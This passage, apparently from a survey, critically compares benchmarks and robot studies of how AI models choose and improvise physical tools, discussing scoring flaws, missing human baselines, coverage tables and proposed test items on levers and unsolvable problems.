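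Qian and colleagues cite GPT-5.4's position below Qwen as a sign that scaling up models isn't enough for this kind of problem, but the gap is too small to support that. They also warn against relying on the ranking of any two models. Their broader finding, that every model fails at least three quarters of the tasks, doesn't depend on this comparison.

### How much the pictures matter

MM-CreativityBench also tests models without pictures. Their gold correct rates were generally lowest in this condition, though the size of the drop varied between models. The pictures therefore provide some useful information that the names and notes don't. Models that took many turns often did as well or better with only the latest close-up than with every picture they had requested.

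This is weaker evidence of visual grounding than it may seem, because most objects look the way people would expect, as in the picture version of Gjerde and colleagues' experiment. A model that relies on what shower rods are usually like will rarely be wrong.

The pictures are also easier to use than a real room. The objects are all in view and named, and their parts are labeled on the object pictures. A person in a real bathroom has to notice that the rod has pads. But that person can squeeze or pull on a pad, while a model depends on notes that are sometimes odd or incomplete. The notes describe the rubber grip of a pen as slightly hot. For the plastic comb on a beard trimmer, they list "specific plastic type" and "durability/sturdiness" but don't specify either.

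Qian and colleagues argue that using generated images lets them control the test. Real photographs would vary in lighting, scale and which parts are hidden, so a model might fail only because it couldn't make out an object. They present the benchmark as a step towards tests in real settings, not a replacement for them.

### Training on guided examples

To see whether models could learn the task, the team trained Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B on 868 other tasks from the database. They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. In these examples, a program went through every object in the scene and looked closely at each part that the database linked to a use like the intended one. GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning for each step. It was given the relevant attributes and, eventually, the gold answer, but had to write as if it were working everything out itself.

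The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same situation. The preferred reply came from the guided examples. For the rejected one, GPT-5.4 had instructions to sound fluent while inventing properties, ignoring evidence and steering away from the gold part. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

−log σ(β × [log(π(good) / π₀(good)) − log(π(bad) / π₀(bad))])

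Here π is the probability the model gives a reply, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the preference counts. The quantity falls when the good reply becomes more likely relative to the bad one than it was at the start.

The team also tried DPO with ordinary mistakes, which GPT-5.4 made when it had no hints and no instruction to be wrong.

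| Training | 4B: gold | 4B: entity | 4B: turns | 8B: gold | 8B: entity | 8B: turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 39.3% | 18.9 | 19.2% | 44.1% | 13.5 |
| Imitation only | 20.4% | 36.9% | 17.9 | 27.3% | 58.9% | 15.6 |
| DPO only, ordinary mistakes | 20.1% | 52.9% | 31.7 | 25.8% | 57.7% | 18.5 |
| DPO only, deliberate mistakes | 24.0% | 54.7% | 12.8 | 26.1% | 50.8% | 9.1 |
| Imitation, then DPO with deliberate mistakes | 41.7% | 58.3% | 6.2 | 39.3% | 58.3% | 8.1 |

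The smaller model's gain of 26 points is about four times the margin of error. It chose the intended object more often, but its choice of part improved more. When it chose the intended object, it picked the right part 72% of the time, up from 40%. The gain was nearly as large with a different answer format, where the gold correct rate was 38.4%.

Qian and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the deliberate mistakes, but they don't report results for a model trained on imitation and then on ordinary mistakes. With DPO alone, the gold correct rates for the two kinds of mistake differed by less than the margin of error. Training on the deliberate mistakes did make the models' searches much shorter.

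### Physical judgement or the database's preferences

Imitation alone made the 4B model inspect nearly every object, but its gold correct rate rose by only five points. After both training stages, it inspected 2.6 objects on average, fewer than before any training, and was right far more often. So the model improved by getting better at predicting which object and part would be the answer, not by inspecting more objects.

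A trained model could do better on this test by judging more accurately what objects can do, or by learning what kind of answer is usually correct in the database. The training and test tasks share a database, a method of choosing answers and distractors, and a problem writer. In all three published cases, the correct answer is a minor component (a rod's end pads, a storage bin's lid panel, a trimmer's guard comb), and a more obvious choice is wrong. A model that learned to skip the obvious object and look for a minor component might do well on this test without understanding materials any better. In a real bathroom, that habit would often make it reject an obvious object that would work, such as a towel.

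According to Qian and colleagues, no scene, object or part appears in both the training and test sets, which rules out simple memorisation of answers. But the two sets together contain 2,472 objects, and most objects in the database are variants of just 400. If the team allowed variants of the same object into both sets, the model had trained on objects very similar to some of the test objects.

The model probably improved because training changed how it used the information it already got from pictures and text, not because it got better at processing images. The team froze the image-processing component, so training couldn't change it, and shrank the training pictures to at most 65,536 pixels, equivalent to a 256-by-256 square.

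One of the published successes also shows that a correct answer can come with poor physical reasoning. The task is to trim wrapping paper without a ruler or cutting mat and keep it from slipping. The trained 8B model chose the lid panel of a storage bin, which is the gold answer. Its explanation was that the panel's smooth surface would stop the paper from shifting, but a smooth surface would more likely let it slide. Its final instructions also left out the panel's most useful feature, a long edge to mark or cut along. The gold correct rate does not cover the explanation, so this counts as a full success.

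The sink case is more encouraging because the database's preferred answer also makes good physical sense. The task is to loosen damp hair and soap from a narrow overflow slot. The untrained 4B model chose a razor blade, while the trained one looked at the blade and then chose the trimmer's comb, whose plastic teeth can rake out soft material more safely.

*MM-CreativityBench* also presents GPT-5.4's classification of the models' errors as evidence of better judgement. After training, the 8B model's physical errors fell from 45.3% to 25.8%, and other kinds of error disappeared. But it's unclear why the figures don't add up to more, since the trained model was still wrong in 60.7% of tasks and GPT-5.4 had to assign every error to a category. Unlike those in *CreativityBench*, the categories also leave out answers that would work but are worse than the gold one, so GPT-5.4 had to classify a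 reasonable alternative as a physical, practical or safety failure.

The paper reports no results for the trained models on problems from another source. Testing them on such problems would be the most direct way to distinguish between the two explanations. MacGyver would suit this test because its human raters accept any workable solution. If the trained models produced more feasible solutions on MacGyver, they would have learned something about objects that doesn't depend on this database.

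### Two findings that conflict with *CreativityBench*

Models often did worse on MM-CreativityBench when more of the objects had similar uses, whereas similar distractors made the tasks in *CreativityBench* easier. Tasks that called for more natural uses were also easier in *CreativityBench*. On MM-CreativityBench, models did no better when the use was more natural, even though they spent more turns on those tasks.

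Differences in how the models get their information could explain the conflicting results on distractors. A model in *CreativityBench* reads about every object at once, so it can use the hint that similar objects may provide. This fits its scores with similar distractors, which fell at first as the scene grew but partly recovered with nine of them. In MM-CreativityBench, GPT-5.4 inspects fewer than two objects on average, so it would miss most of the hint but still face the harder choice between objects that can do nearly the same job.

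Human annotators kept only tasks in which each similar object had an identifiable flaw, so the model has to find that flaw. This check could also explain why unusual uses weren't harder, since the annotators may have removed tasks in which a more ordinary solution worked better. Qian and colleagues suggest instead that a natural use tends to have more plausible alternatives, which cancels out the advantage of familiarity.

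Both results could also be partly chance. If the 333 tasks divide evenly into scenes with similar, dissimilar and mixed distractors, each group has 111. At a gold correct rate of about 20%, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. With five or six levels of naturalness, each level has only about 60 tasks, and the margin rises to 14 points. Agreement between models is only weak evidence against chance, because they all answered the same tasks, and every model would score lower on a group that happened to contain hard problems. Researchers could test the explanations by giving models the same tasks as text, with all the attributes listed at once. If similar distractors then helped, the way the objects were presented would explain the difference.

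### No human scores

Qian and colleagues don't report human scores on MM-CreativityBench, so we can't tell whether 24% is good or bad by human standards. Human scores could also help explain why people did so poorly on *CreativityBench*. The team blamed the amount of reading, most of which pictures remove. If people did far better with pictures, that would support the team's explanation, but if they kept choosing objects other than the gold answer, it would be more likely that the tasks have several good answers. The annotators who checked the tasks don't provide a human baseline, because they already knew the gold answers.

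## Tests with pictures of tools, human demonstrations and robots

PhysToolBench also uses pictures but, unlike MM-CreativityBench, includes human scores. Five people each got about 90% of the questions right, while the best of 32 models got 62%. PhysTool-Bench, a separate benchmark, covers using professional tools in the right order, and ToolDex takes its questions from recordings of people using tools. In most of these tests, a model only has to name the tool. Other researchers have had a robot use the tool in a simulator or a laboratory, and some tools that looked right didn't work.

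### Recognising, understanding and replacing tools

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PhysToolBench*, give a model a task and a picture of several numbered objects, and tell it that nothing else is available. The model answers with the numbers of the objects it needs, or "None" if nothing would work. There are three levels, and the middle one has three parts:

- Easy: recognise the usual tool, such as a kitchen knife for cutting vegetables.
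- Medium, attributes: choose the tool with the right property, such as a cast-iron skillet for very high heat.
- Medium, combinations: find all the objects that have to work together, such as a remote control and its batteries.
- Medium, broken tools: notice that the obvious tool won't work, such as a plunger with a crack in it.
- Hard: find a substitute when the usual tool is missing, such as a coin for tightening a flat-head screw.

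Five members of the team spent three weeks thinking up cases. GPT-4o drew about 90% of the pictures, and the team photographed the rest.

| Level | Five people, worst to best | GPT-5 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok-4 | All models, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 91.7–96.2% | 90.2% | 93.0% | 78.1% | 73.7% | 7.0–93.0% |
| Attributes | 87.8–93.6% | 63.8% | 67.0% | 48.4% | 46.3% | 1.6–70.7% |
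| Combinations | 85.1–90.8% | 50.4% | 46.8% | 46.1% | 30.5% | 0–50.4% |
| Broken tools | 90.4–94.0% | 36.8% | 22.9% | 45.8% | 52.4% | 0–56.0% |
| Hard | 81.7–89.1% | 46.0% | 49.5% | 36.1% | 39.6% | 1.0–49.5% |
| Overall | 87.9–93.2% | 62.2% | 61.6% | 54.5% | 52.3% | 4.3–62.2% |

GPT-5 nearly matched people on the Easy questions, but its score fell by 44 points on the Hard ones, while people's scores fell by only 7 to 10. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The Hard questions are the closest to creative tool use, but the substitute is always in the picture, and some of the tricks, such as using a coin as a screwdriver, are well known.

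Some answers may also be debatable. In one of the team's early cases, someone needs to handle a hot pot without getting burned, and the correct tool is cotton gloves, even though insulated gloves and a heat insulation pad hang beside them. The team reviewed its cases and dropped about a third, possibly including this one.

Zhang and colleagues were surprised that models did worse with broken tools than on the Hard questions, and concluded that models rely on shallow associations between tools and jobs. GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse with broken tools, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and the three largest Qwen2.5-VL models did better. Some of the difference probably comes from how readily a model answers "None". Prismatic-7B, a small model that strongly tended to answer "None" whatever the question, got the highest score with broken tools (56.0%) and the lowest on the Easy questions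 (7.0%). GPT-5 would apparently have done better with broken tools if it had always answered "None". A model can therefore score well here through caution as well as understanding, as with MacGyver's unsolvable problems.

Models also seem to have missed the damage because they didn't process each object in enough detail. When a separate program cut each object out of the picture so that the model could examine it alone, GPT-5's score with broken tools rose from 36.8% to 54.8% and GPT-4o's from 35.5% to 45.8%. The team reports no results for this method on the other levels, so we can't tell whether close-ups also made the models reject tools that were fine.

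Training on robot data didn't reliably improve scores. RoboBrain 2 is a family of models for robots developed from Qwen2.5-VL. Its 7-billion-parameter version scored 34.9%, compared with 40.7% for the original, while its smallest version did slightly better than the original. Four small models that other teams have built into robot control systems scored between 5% and 16%.

### Listing tools and putting them in order

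*Beyond APIs* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced PhysTool-Bench, which has 2,510 generated scenes from workshops, farms, clinics and other places. On average, a scene contains 8.6 tools, and the job requires 3.1 of them. In the recognition task, the model lists every tool it can see. In the planning task, it reads an instruction for a job, such as repairing a broken trace on a circuit board, and names the necessary tools in order of use.

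For recognition, the main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of listed tools that are really there) with recall (the share of tools there that the model listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a scene contains nine tools and a model lists six, five of them correctly, its precision is 83%, its recall is 56% and its F1 is 67%. The main score for planning is exact match, which requires all the right tools and no others, in a correct order. The table shows six of the 13 models. The other seven had exact match scores of 6.0% or less.

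| Test-taker | Recognition: F1 | Planning: F1, ignoring order | Planning: right tools in order, extras allowed | Planning: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 67.3% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 59.5% | 24.7% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking | 53.2% | 54.4% | 18.2% | 9.3% |
| Kimi-VL, thinking | 52.9% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 62.4% | 56.3% | 20.8% | 5.7% |
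| GPT-4o | 58.5% | 55.9% | 23.0% | 5.6% |
| One person, 100 scenes | not reported | 80.6% | 49% | 38% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is functional commonsense, their term for the ability to match the tools in view to the job, rather than perception. They point to the drop from Gemini's 58.7% on recognition to its 21.0% on planning. But the planning score counts only exact matches, which is much stricter than the measure used for recognition. By F1, Gemini and three other models did better on planning than on recognition, and the other nine did worse. Gemini found 67.9% of the needed tools on average. If it had the same chance of finding each one, it would find all three tools needed in a typical scene about 0.679³ = 31% of the time, close to the 32.1% it achieved when extra tools were allowed. Most of the drop could therefore come from requiring several correct choices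 at once.

Another argument relies on Grounding DINO, a program that locates objects in pictures. It found 70.5% of the tools, compared with about 57% for Gemini, so the tools must have been visible. However, Grounding DINO received a list of the tools' names and only had to locate them, while the models had to name the tools themselves. Qwen3-VL-Plus also found 65.4% of the tools, only five points less than Grounding DINO.

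The team examined 100 of Gemini's failures by hand. Of the needed tools that Gemini left out, it had listed 41.3% in the recognition task, so it had recognised them but failed to match them to the job. Another 36.7% were clearly visible, but Gemini missed them in both tasks. The remaining 22% were hidden or too small to recognise. More than half of the omissions therefore began with a failure to recognise the tool. Of the tools that Gemini wrongly selected, 40% weren't in the picture.

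PhysTool-Bench also penalises improvising. Gemini 3.1 Pro finalised the answer key, with instructions to prefer "professional-grade methods over amateur workarounds", such as a heat gun over electrical tape for car wiring. This may have given Gemini an advantage when it took the test itself. Its exact match score was almost twice that of the next model, but it did not lead in recognition, where the answer key depends only on what the picture contains.

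Some of the required sequences are also debatable. For a wooden picture frame, a model chose all seven correct tools but put the sandpaper before the glue instead of at the end. This counts as a failure, although many woodworkers sand the pieces before assembly.

The human comparison uses one member of the team, who got an exact match on 38% of scenes overall and 75% of those in very familiar fields, so specialist knowledge evidently matters a great deal. Using generated pictures seems to matter less, since exact match was 19.4% on 201 scenes with real photographs and 19.9% on scenes with generated pictures.

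### Recorded demonstrations

*TOOLDEX* (Elmoghany, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of people doing tabletop jobs such as crushing nuts, stirring coffee and collecting sand. Eight cameras surrounded the table, and the person wore a headset with two more. The dataset contains 60 hours of video in 10,853 short trials, with 45 tools and 16 kinds of action. It tracks the position of the hands, the tool and the material being worked on, including soft materials such as dough.

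The team deliberately included unusual tools, such as a book, a cup and a pan. But they listed the substitutes for each job in advance, and the people followed a script. The recordings therefore show how people use an unusual tool but not how they come up with the idea of using it.

In the selection test, a model sees the table with the demonstrated tool and four or five others, and lists every tool that could do the job. Its answer counts as correct if the list includes the tool used in the recording. In the localisation test, the model draws a box around each tool. The score is the area where its box and the correct box overlap, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, so 1 is a perfect match. The score covers only tools that the model named correctly.

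| Model | Tool selection | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.0% | 0.891 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.0% | 0.641 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 0.564 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.1% | 0.010 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.6% | 0.050 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.2% | 0.300 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 63.8% | 0.004 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.7% | 0.003 |

The scoring rule makes 80% less impressive than it sounds. A model that listed everything on the table would always be right, and one that picked three of the five or six tools at random would be right 50–60% of the time. Elmoghany and colleagues don't report how long the lists were, but they note that the Qwen models drew fewer boxes and often chose the most common tool, which would lower their scores under this rule. The rule can also be too strict. If the person in the recording crushed the nuts with a pestle, a model that named only the rolling pin would fail, although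 the team considers a rolling pin plausible. The team acknowledges that the scoring is permissive and suggests having people list the acceptable tools for each job.

Localisation is a more demanding test of visual grounding, and GPT-6 Astra was far ahead. The scores near zero are suspicious, because a model that can name the tools on a table should be able to locate them at least roughly. The prompt asked for pixel coordinates, with the horizontal one first. The team saw that Gemini sometimes drew long horizontal boxes around upright objects, as would happen if it gave the vertical coordinate first. Its score may therefore reflect the answer format more than its vision.

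In a third test, models planned the tool's path across the picture. GPT-6 Astra produced a path that the team could score in 89.4% of cases, but a path that could be scored would not necessarily have worked. Even the most accurate model, Gemini Robotics ER, was off by an average of about 230 pixels in a picture 1,280 pixels wide. When the task was to crush nuts with a pestle, it moved the pestle to the nuts but left out the repeated grinding.

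The team also used the recordings to control simulated robot hands in six jobs. An attempt counted as a success if the hand followed the recorded movement to the end without straying too far, which is only indirect evidence that the nuts got crushed. Copying the human movements succeeded 14.0% of the time, while two methods that let the robot practise by trial and error reached 40.5% and 55.1%. These systems aren't language models, and the researchers chose the tool for them. Still, the choice of tool greatly affected how hard the movement was. The method with the highest average success rate scooped nuts successfully 66.8% of the time with a ladle but only 31.3% with a scooper.

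Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) present *TriPhysBench* as a test for robots and similar agents. Its questions are about quantities in videos, such as the kinetic energy of a moving hand, and its "tools" are for looking up facts and calculating, so it doesn't test the choice of physical tools.

### Designing a tool in simulation

The tests described so far score solutions using a written answer key or human raters. Having a simulator or robot carry out a solution shows whether it works, so any tool that does the job can count as correct.

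In *VLMGINEER* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a multimodal model designs tools for a robot arm. The model receives a picture of the scene, a description of the task and the simulator's source code. It writes several designs made of simple shapes and several plans for moving each one. A program attaches each tool to the simulated arm, carries out the plan and scores the result from 0 to 1. The best designs go back to the model, which changes one feature or combines two designs, and the cycle repeats.

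In one of the 12 tasks, the robot has to gather small balls. The balls bounced out of the top of the first scoop, so a later version had guardrails. A rater who read a written description of the first scoop might well have thought it would work, because the fault only shows once the balls start moving.

Gao and colleagues report that the final designs scored an average of 64.7% higher than tools the model built from instructions written by a robotics researcher, a language-model researcher and an undergraduate. But each person had only five minutes to write the instructions and couldn't revise them after seeing the tool fail. The team's comparison shows that revision improved the model's designs, so part of the lead probably comes from the model having more attempts.

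The designs also did better than four ordinary tools, including a stick and a spatula, by an average of 24.3%. This is less surprising, because nobody had optimised those tools for the tasks. VLMgineer can also make a tool in almost any shape, while someone improvising has to use what's there. All the tests were in simulation, so it's unclear how well the tools would work if they were built.

### Choosing a substitute for a real robot

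*Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) uses real robots to test existing objects as tools in three tasks. In the first, a robot arm that can pull a puck closer with a toy hockey stick has to do it without the stick. The alternatives are two crowbars, two canes, a selfie stick, a yoga stick and a curtain hanger. In the second, the arm has to scoop up sweets without its wooden spoon. In the third, a four-legged robot needs something to stand on to reach a shelf.

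Their method works out which properties of the original tool matter by testing altered, or counterfactual, versions of it:

1. GPT-5.2 suggests properties that might affect success, such as the length of the stick or the angle of its blade.
2. A program changes one property at a time in a 3D model of the stick, and a simulated robot tries each version.
3. If changing a property affects success, the method keeps that property and records the range of values that work.
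4. For each new object, the program stretches and bends the model of the stick until it matches the object's shape as closely as possible, then checks whether the resulting values are within the working ranges.

For pulling, the length and thickness of the shaft, the length and angle of the blade, and the weight mattered, but the width and thickness of the blade hardly did.

The researchers tried every object on the real robot to see which ones worked. If a task had two suitable objects, a method's score was the fraction of those two that it ranked in its top two choices. The numbers of suitable objects in this table are inferred from the averages and spreads of the scores.

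| Task | Suitable objects | Guessing | GPT-5.2 | Counterfactual method | Simulating every object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling | 2 of 7 | 29% | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| Scooping | 2 of 9 | 22% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| Stepping | 3 of 8 | 38% | 0% | 67% | 100% |

GPT-5.2, choosing from a picture of the objects, did worse than guessing, and giving it their exact shapes didn't help. Akbulut and colleagues report that methods relying on appearance ranked the crowbars too highly. The crowbars were long and hooked but too heavy for the robot arm. A rater who read "pull the puck closer with the crowbar" would probably have approved the plan, which might work for a person. As with the toy bear's box, whether an object suits the task depends on who is using it.

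The successful counterfactual method also relied on GPT-5.2 to suggest which properties mattered, and GPT-5.2 missed only about 4% of the relevant ones, so these results don't show that it lacks information about tools. It identified weight as possibly important but had no way to weigh the crowbar, while the counterfactual method could measure the load when the arm lifted an object. The comparison would have been fairer if GPT-5.2 had received the objects' weights and the arm's limit. Twenty-two people also judged which properties mattered, but they didn't choose tools, so the main task has no human score.

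The simulator also wrongly predicted the real robot's results for two of the 24 objects, a toy shoe that bent and a metal spoon with unevenly distributed weight. These errors may be why the score on scooping was only 50% even when every object was simulated.

### Finding the working part by trial

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A²-VLA*, studied a problem closer to part-level reasoning, in which the robot already has the new tool and must work out which part of it to use and at what angle. Its task is to move a keyring from one peg to another, cut through sand and put the cut portion in a bowl, or lift a plate onto a higher level.

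When GPT-6 Astra directly identified the working part of an unfamiliar tool, the simulated robot succeeded 37.8% of the time. In the full method, GPT-6 Astra first studies demonstrations with other tools and develops procedures for finding the working part, which raised success to about 62%. Then testing its choice in simulation and revising it raised success to 86.1%.

In the keyring task, the first part GPT-6 Astra chose missed the ring, and the next one failed to enter it. Another attempt picked up the ring, but the hooked part tilted forward and the ring slid off. The final revision kept that part nearly horizontal during the lift and held the ring. CreativityBench and MM-CreativityBench would score these last two attempts the same, because an answer such as "use the hook near the tip" could describe either.

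Success was much lower on a real robot. With unfamiliar tools, the full method succeeded in 35.3% of 150 attempts, compared with 22.0% without the simulated revisions. In a separate condition, GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot's movements directly and succeeded in 25.0% of 60 attempts. With so few attempts, the ten-point difference between direct control and the full method could be due to chance.

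When people specified the working part instead, the robot still succeeded only 47.3% of the time. Most of the full method's failures may therefore have come from the robot's movements rather than from a poor choice of part. Zhou and colleagues included this condition to separate the two causes. Without such a comparison, we can't tell from a failed attempt whether the idea was bad.

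## What the benchmarks cover and what they leave out

Robot tests can show whether a tool works, but they use few objects and rarely grade how unusual an idea is. Written tests cover far more objects and ideas, none of which are physically tested. Comparing thirteen benchmarks on the same ten dimensions shows which abilities they test together and which they leave out.

### Thirteen benchmarks on ten dimensions

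In the table below, "Yes" means that most tasks require the ability, and "Part" means that only some tasks, or one version of the test, require it. Six columns need more specific rules:

- Parts: "Yes" if the answer has to name the part, "Part" if a good answer often depends on a particular part but needn't name it.
- Graded creativity: "Yes" if the makers rate how unusual each use is on a scale, "Part" if they only separate usual uses from unusual ones.
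- Distractors: "Yes" if the makers chose the wrong options for the task, "Part" if a template supplies them or they just happen to be in the scene.
- Visual grounding: "Yes" if the answer depends on something that only the picture shows, "Part" if names or written notes supply much of it.
- Execution: "Yes" if a robot or physics simulator tries out the solutions and the outcome decides the score.
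- Human baseline: "Yes" if at least ten people from outside the team each took the same test, "Part" if fewer people took it, if the score pools their answers, or if the conditions differed.

"Unlikely substitutes" are the 20 problems by Gjerde and colleagues, and "Robot substitutes" are the pulling, scooping and stepping tasks by Akbulut and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Attributes | Affordances | Parts | Unusual use | Graded creativity | Distractors | Visual grounding | Interaction | Execution | Human baseline |
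|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Part | Yes | No | Part | No | Yes | No | No | No | Part |
| PROST | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Part | No | No | No | No |
| NEWTON | Yes | Part | No | Part | No | Part | No | No | No | No |
| MacGyver | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| EscapeBench | Part | Yes | No | Part | No | Part | No | Yes | No | Part |
| Unlikely substitutes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Part | No | No | Yes |
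| Affordance20Q | Yes | Yes | Part | No | No | Part | No | Yes | No | Part |
| CreativityBench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Part | No | Yes |
| MM-CreativityBench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | No | No |
| PhysToolBench | Part | Yes | No | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | No | No | Part |
| PhysTool-Bench | No | Part | No | No | No | Part | Yes | No | No | Part |
| ToolDex | Part | Yes | No | Part | No | Part | Yes | No | Part | No |
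| Robot substitutes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | No |

Some of these entries are judgement calls, and a "Yes" doesn't mean that a benchmark measures the ability well. For example, CreativityBench gets a "Yes" for graded creativity despite the problems with its levels.

Only CreativityBench and MM-CreativityBench require the model to name a part of an object, and neither tries out the answers. None of the four benchmarks that fully test visual grounding has a full human baseline. The best comparisons between people and models therefore come mainly from tests where people read about objects, although people normally improvise with objects they can see.

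### The two published coverage tables

The papers on *CreativityBench* and MM-CreativityBench each contain a table comparing the new benchmark with earlier ones. Both tables distinguish full, partial and no credit, but the merged table below counts full or partial credit as "Yes". Only the later table, by Qian and colleagues, has a column for visual grounding.

| Benchmark | Creative tool use | Affordances | Attributes | Parts | Creativity levels | Distractors | Visual grounding |
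|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROST | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| NEWTON | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Creation-MMBench | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| VillagerBench | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| VisEscape | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| PIQA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| MacGyver | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Tables differ | Yes |
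| EscapeBench | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Tables differ | Yes |
| CreativityBench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| MM-CreativityBench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two tables agree on whether a benchmark gets any credit in 52 of the 54 cells they share. The other two cells are for distractors in MacGyver and EscapeBench, which get credit in the earlier table but not in the later one. Both also get credit for visual grounding in the later table, although their standard versions contain only text. Someone most likely swapped the distractor and visual grounding cells in both rows. Swapping them back would make the tables agree and would fit how MacGyver was made, since GPT-4 added distractors to its problems in a separate step.

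Two of the benchmarks have little to do with improvising. *Creation-MMBench* (2025) tests creative responses to images, with 765 cases across 51 kinds of task and grading criteria specific to each case. Both coverage tables mistakenly cite the MacGyver paper as the source of this benchmark. VillagerBench comes from a 2024 paper on coordinating several AI agents in the video game Minecraft. *CreativityBench* groups it with VisEscape as a test of exploration and decision-making.

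In each table, only the benchmark that the paper introduces gets credit in every column. This is partly because the earlier benchmarks don't score parts, which is a real difference, and partly because the team chose the columns. Neither table has a column for human baselines, accepting more than one solution, or trying solutions out. MacGyver would get credit for two of these and MM-CreativityBench for none.

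A few entries also look wrong. EscapeBench gets credit for creativity levels, but the three versions of each game have the same solutions. It gets no credit for attributes, although players of the normal version have to infer uses from them. NEWTON gets no credit for affordances, even though one of its scenarios involves choosing an object that could drive a nail.

### Combining several objects

Taping chopsticks to a pair of tongs to lengthen them makes a tool from objects that would each fail alone. CreativityBench and MM-CreativityBench don't allow answers like this, because the answer is always one part of one object. MacGyver accepts combinations but doesn't report separate scores for them. EscapeBench includes crafting, but only the combinations in its script work. PhysToolBench also includes combinations, but some are ordinary sets, such as a remote control and its batteries.

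Construction benchmarks test a related skill. In *BuildArena* (2025), language models build vehicles, bridges and rockets in a physics-based environment. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (2025) uses an environment called BesiegeField, where a model writes a program that assembles a machine to do a job in simulation, such as throwing, lifting or flying. The machine scores zero if its components collide badly or don't attach properly.

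*LMBuild* (2026) also has models assemble 3D structures. The systems it tested did much better on structure and appearance than on including all the working parts, making them move correctly and producing something that operated in simulation. They also had trouble making a special part when no available component was suitable, a task close to improvising.

These benchmarks still differ from improvising with household objects because they mostly provide parts meant for building, such as wheels and joints. Someone who tapes chopsticks to tongs, for example, also has to judge whether the tape will hold.

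A suitable test item might place a gold ring at the bottom of a narrow plastic pipe, 55 centimetres down. The solver has a 40-centimetre wooden rod, a 30-centimetre ruler, a roll of tape, chewing gum and a magnet. Neither the rod nor the ruler is long enough alone, but joined with a 10-centimetre overlap they reach 60 centimetres, and gum on the end can pick up the ring. The magnet is a distractor, since gold isn't magnetic. Graders could separately score the choice of objects, the way the solver joins them, and whether the result is long enough.

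### Quantities such as force and size

PROST and NEWTON test whether a model knows which object is heavier or stiffer, but improvising often depends on whether an object is heavy or stiff enough for the task. MacGyver includes some size constraints, such as tongs that are slightly too short, but doesn't score this kind of reasoning separately.

*CreativityBench* uses a database that describes the size, thickness and mass of parts, and its error classification includes a category for objects that lack enough stability, mass or precision. But its gold correct rate does not distinguish between a model that compared quantities and one that simply picked a part that sounded right.

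Akbulut and colleagues come closer because their method finds working ranges for properties such as length and weight, but it covers only three tasks, and the simulator takes the measurements. TriPhysBench tests quantities but not tool choice.

Levers would make good test items because the answer depends on a simple calculation. Suppose someone wants to raise one edge of a 60-kilogram paving slab and can push down with at most 200 newtons, roughly the weight of 20 kilograms. Raising one edge takes about half the slab's weight, or 294 newtons. If a brick serves as the pivot and must stay 10 centimetres from the lifting end of the lever, the necessary push is

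294 × 10 / (length of lever in centimetres − 10)

A 20-centimetre screwdriver would need a push of 294 newtons, which is too much, while a strong 45-centimetre fireplace poker would need only 84. The shortest lever that works is just under 25 centimetres, so researchers could vary the poker's length around that point and check whether the model's answer changes there. A model that had only learned that pokers make good levers would keep choosing the poker when it was too short.

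### Recognising that nothing will work

MacGyver and PhysToolBench both include problems that none of the available objects can solve. They therefore test whether a model can tell when no object will work, but neither fully separates this ability from a general tendency to call problems solvable or unsolvable.

Other tests are not designed to measure whether a model can recognize an unsolvable problem. Every problem in CreativityBench and MM-CreativityBench has a gold answer. *GROW²* (2026) tests a method for robot tool use in 100 simulated scenes, each with three to five candidate tools, at least one of which works. When Qian and colleagues tried MacGyver problems with pictures, they asked the model whether each problem was solvable, but none of their six scores measured whether its answer was correct.

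Researchers could fix the problem with pairs of nearly identical items, giving credit only if the model gets both right. Han and colleagues used the same kind of scoring for PROST. In the paving-slab problem, the poker could be 45 centimetres long in one version and 22 in the other, with no other way to raise the slab. The shorter poker would need a push of 245 newtons, so the right answer is that the person can't raise the slab. A model that always proposed a solution or always refused would fail every pair.

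### Safety of improvised solutions

An improvised solution can work and still be dangerous. *MacGyver*'s annotators made a single judgement about whether someone could reach the goal both safely and reasonably. *CreativityBench* includes safety in its uniqueness check and error classification. Neither benchmark produces a safety score. A model that chooses the wrong object gets no credit, whether its plan is harmless or likely to injure someone.

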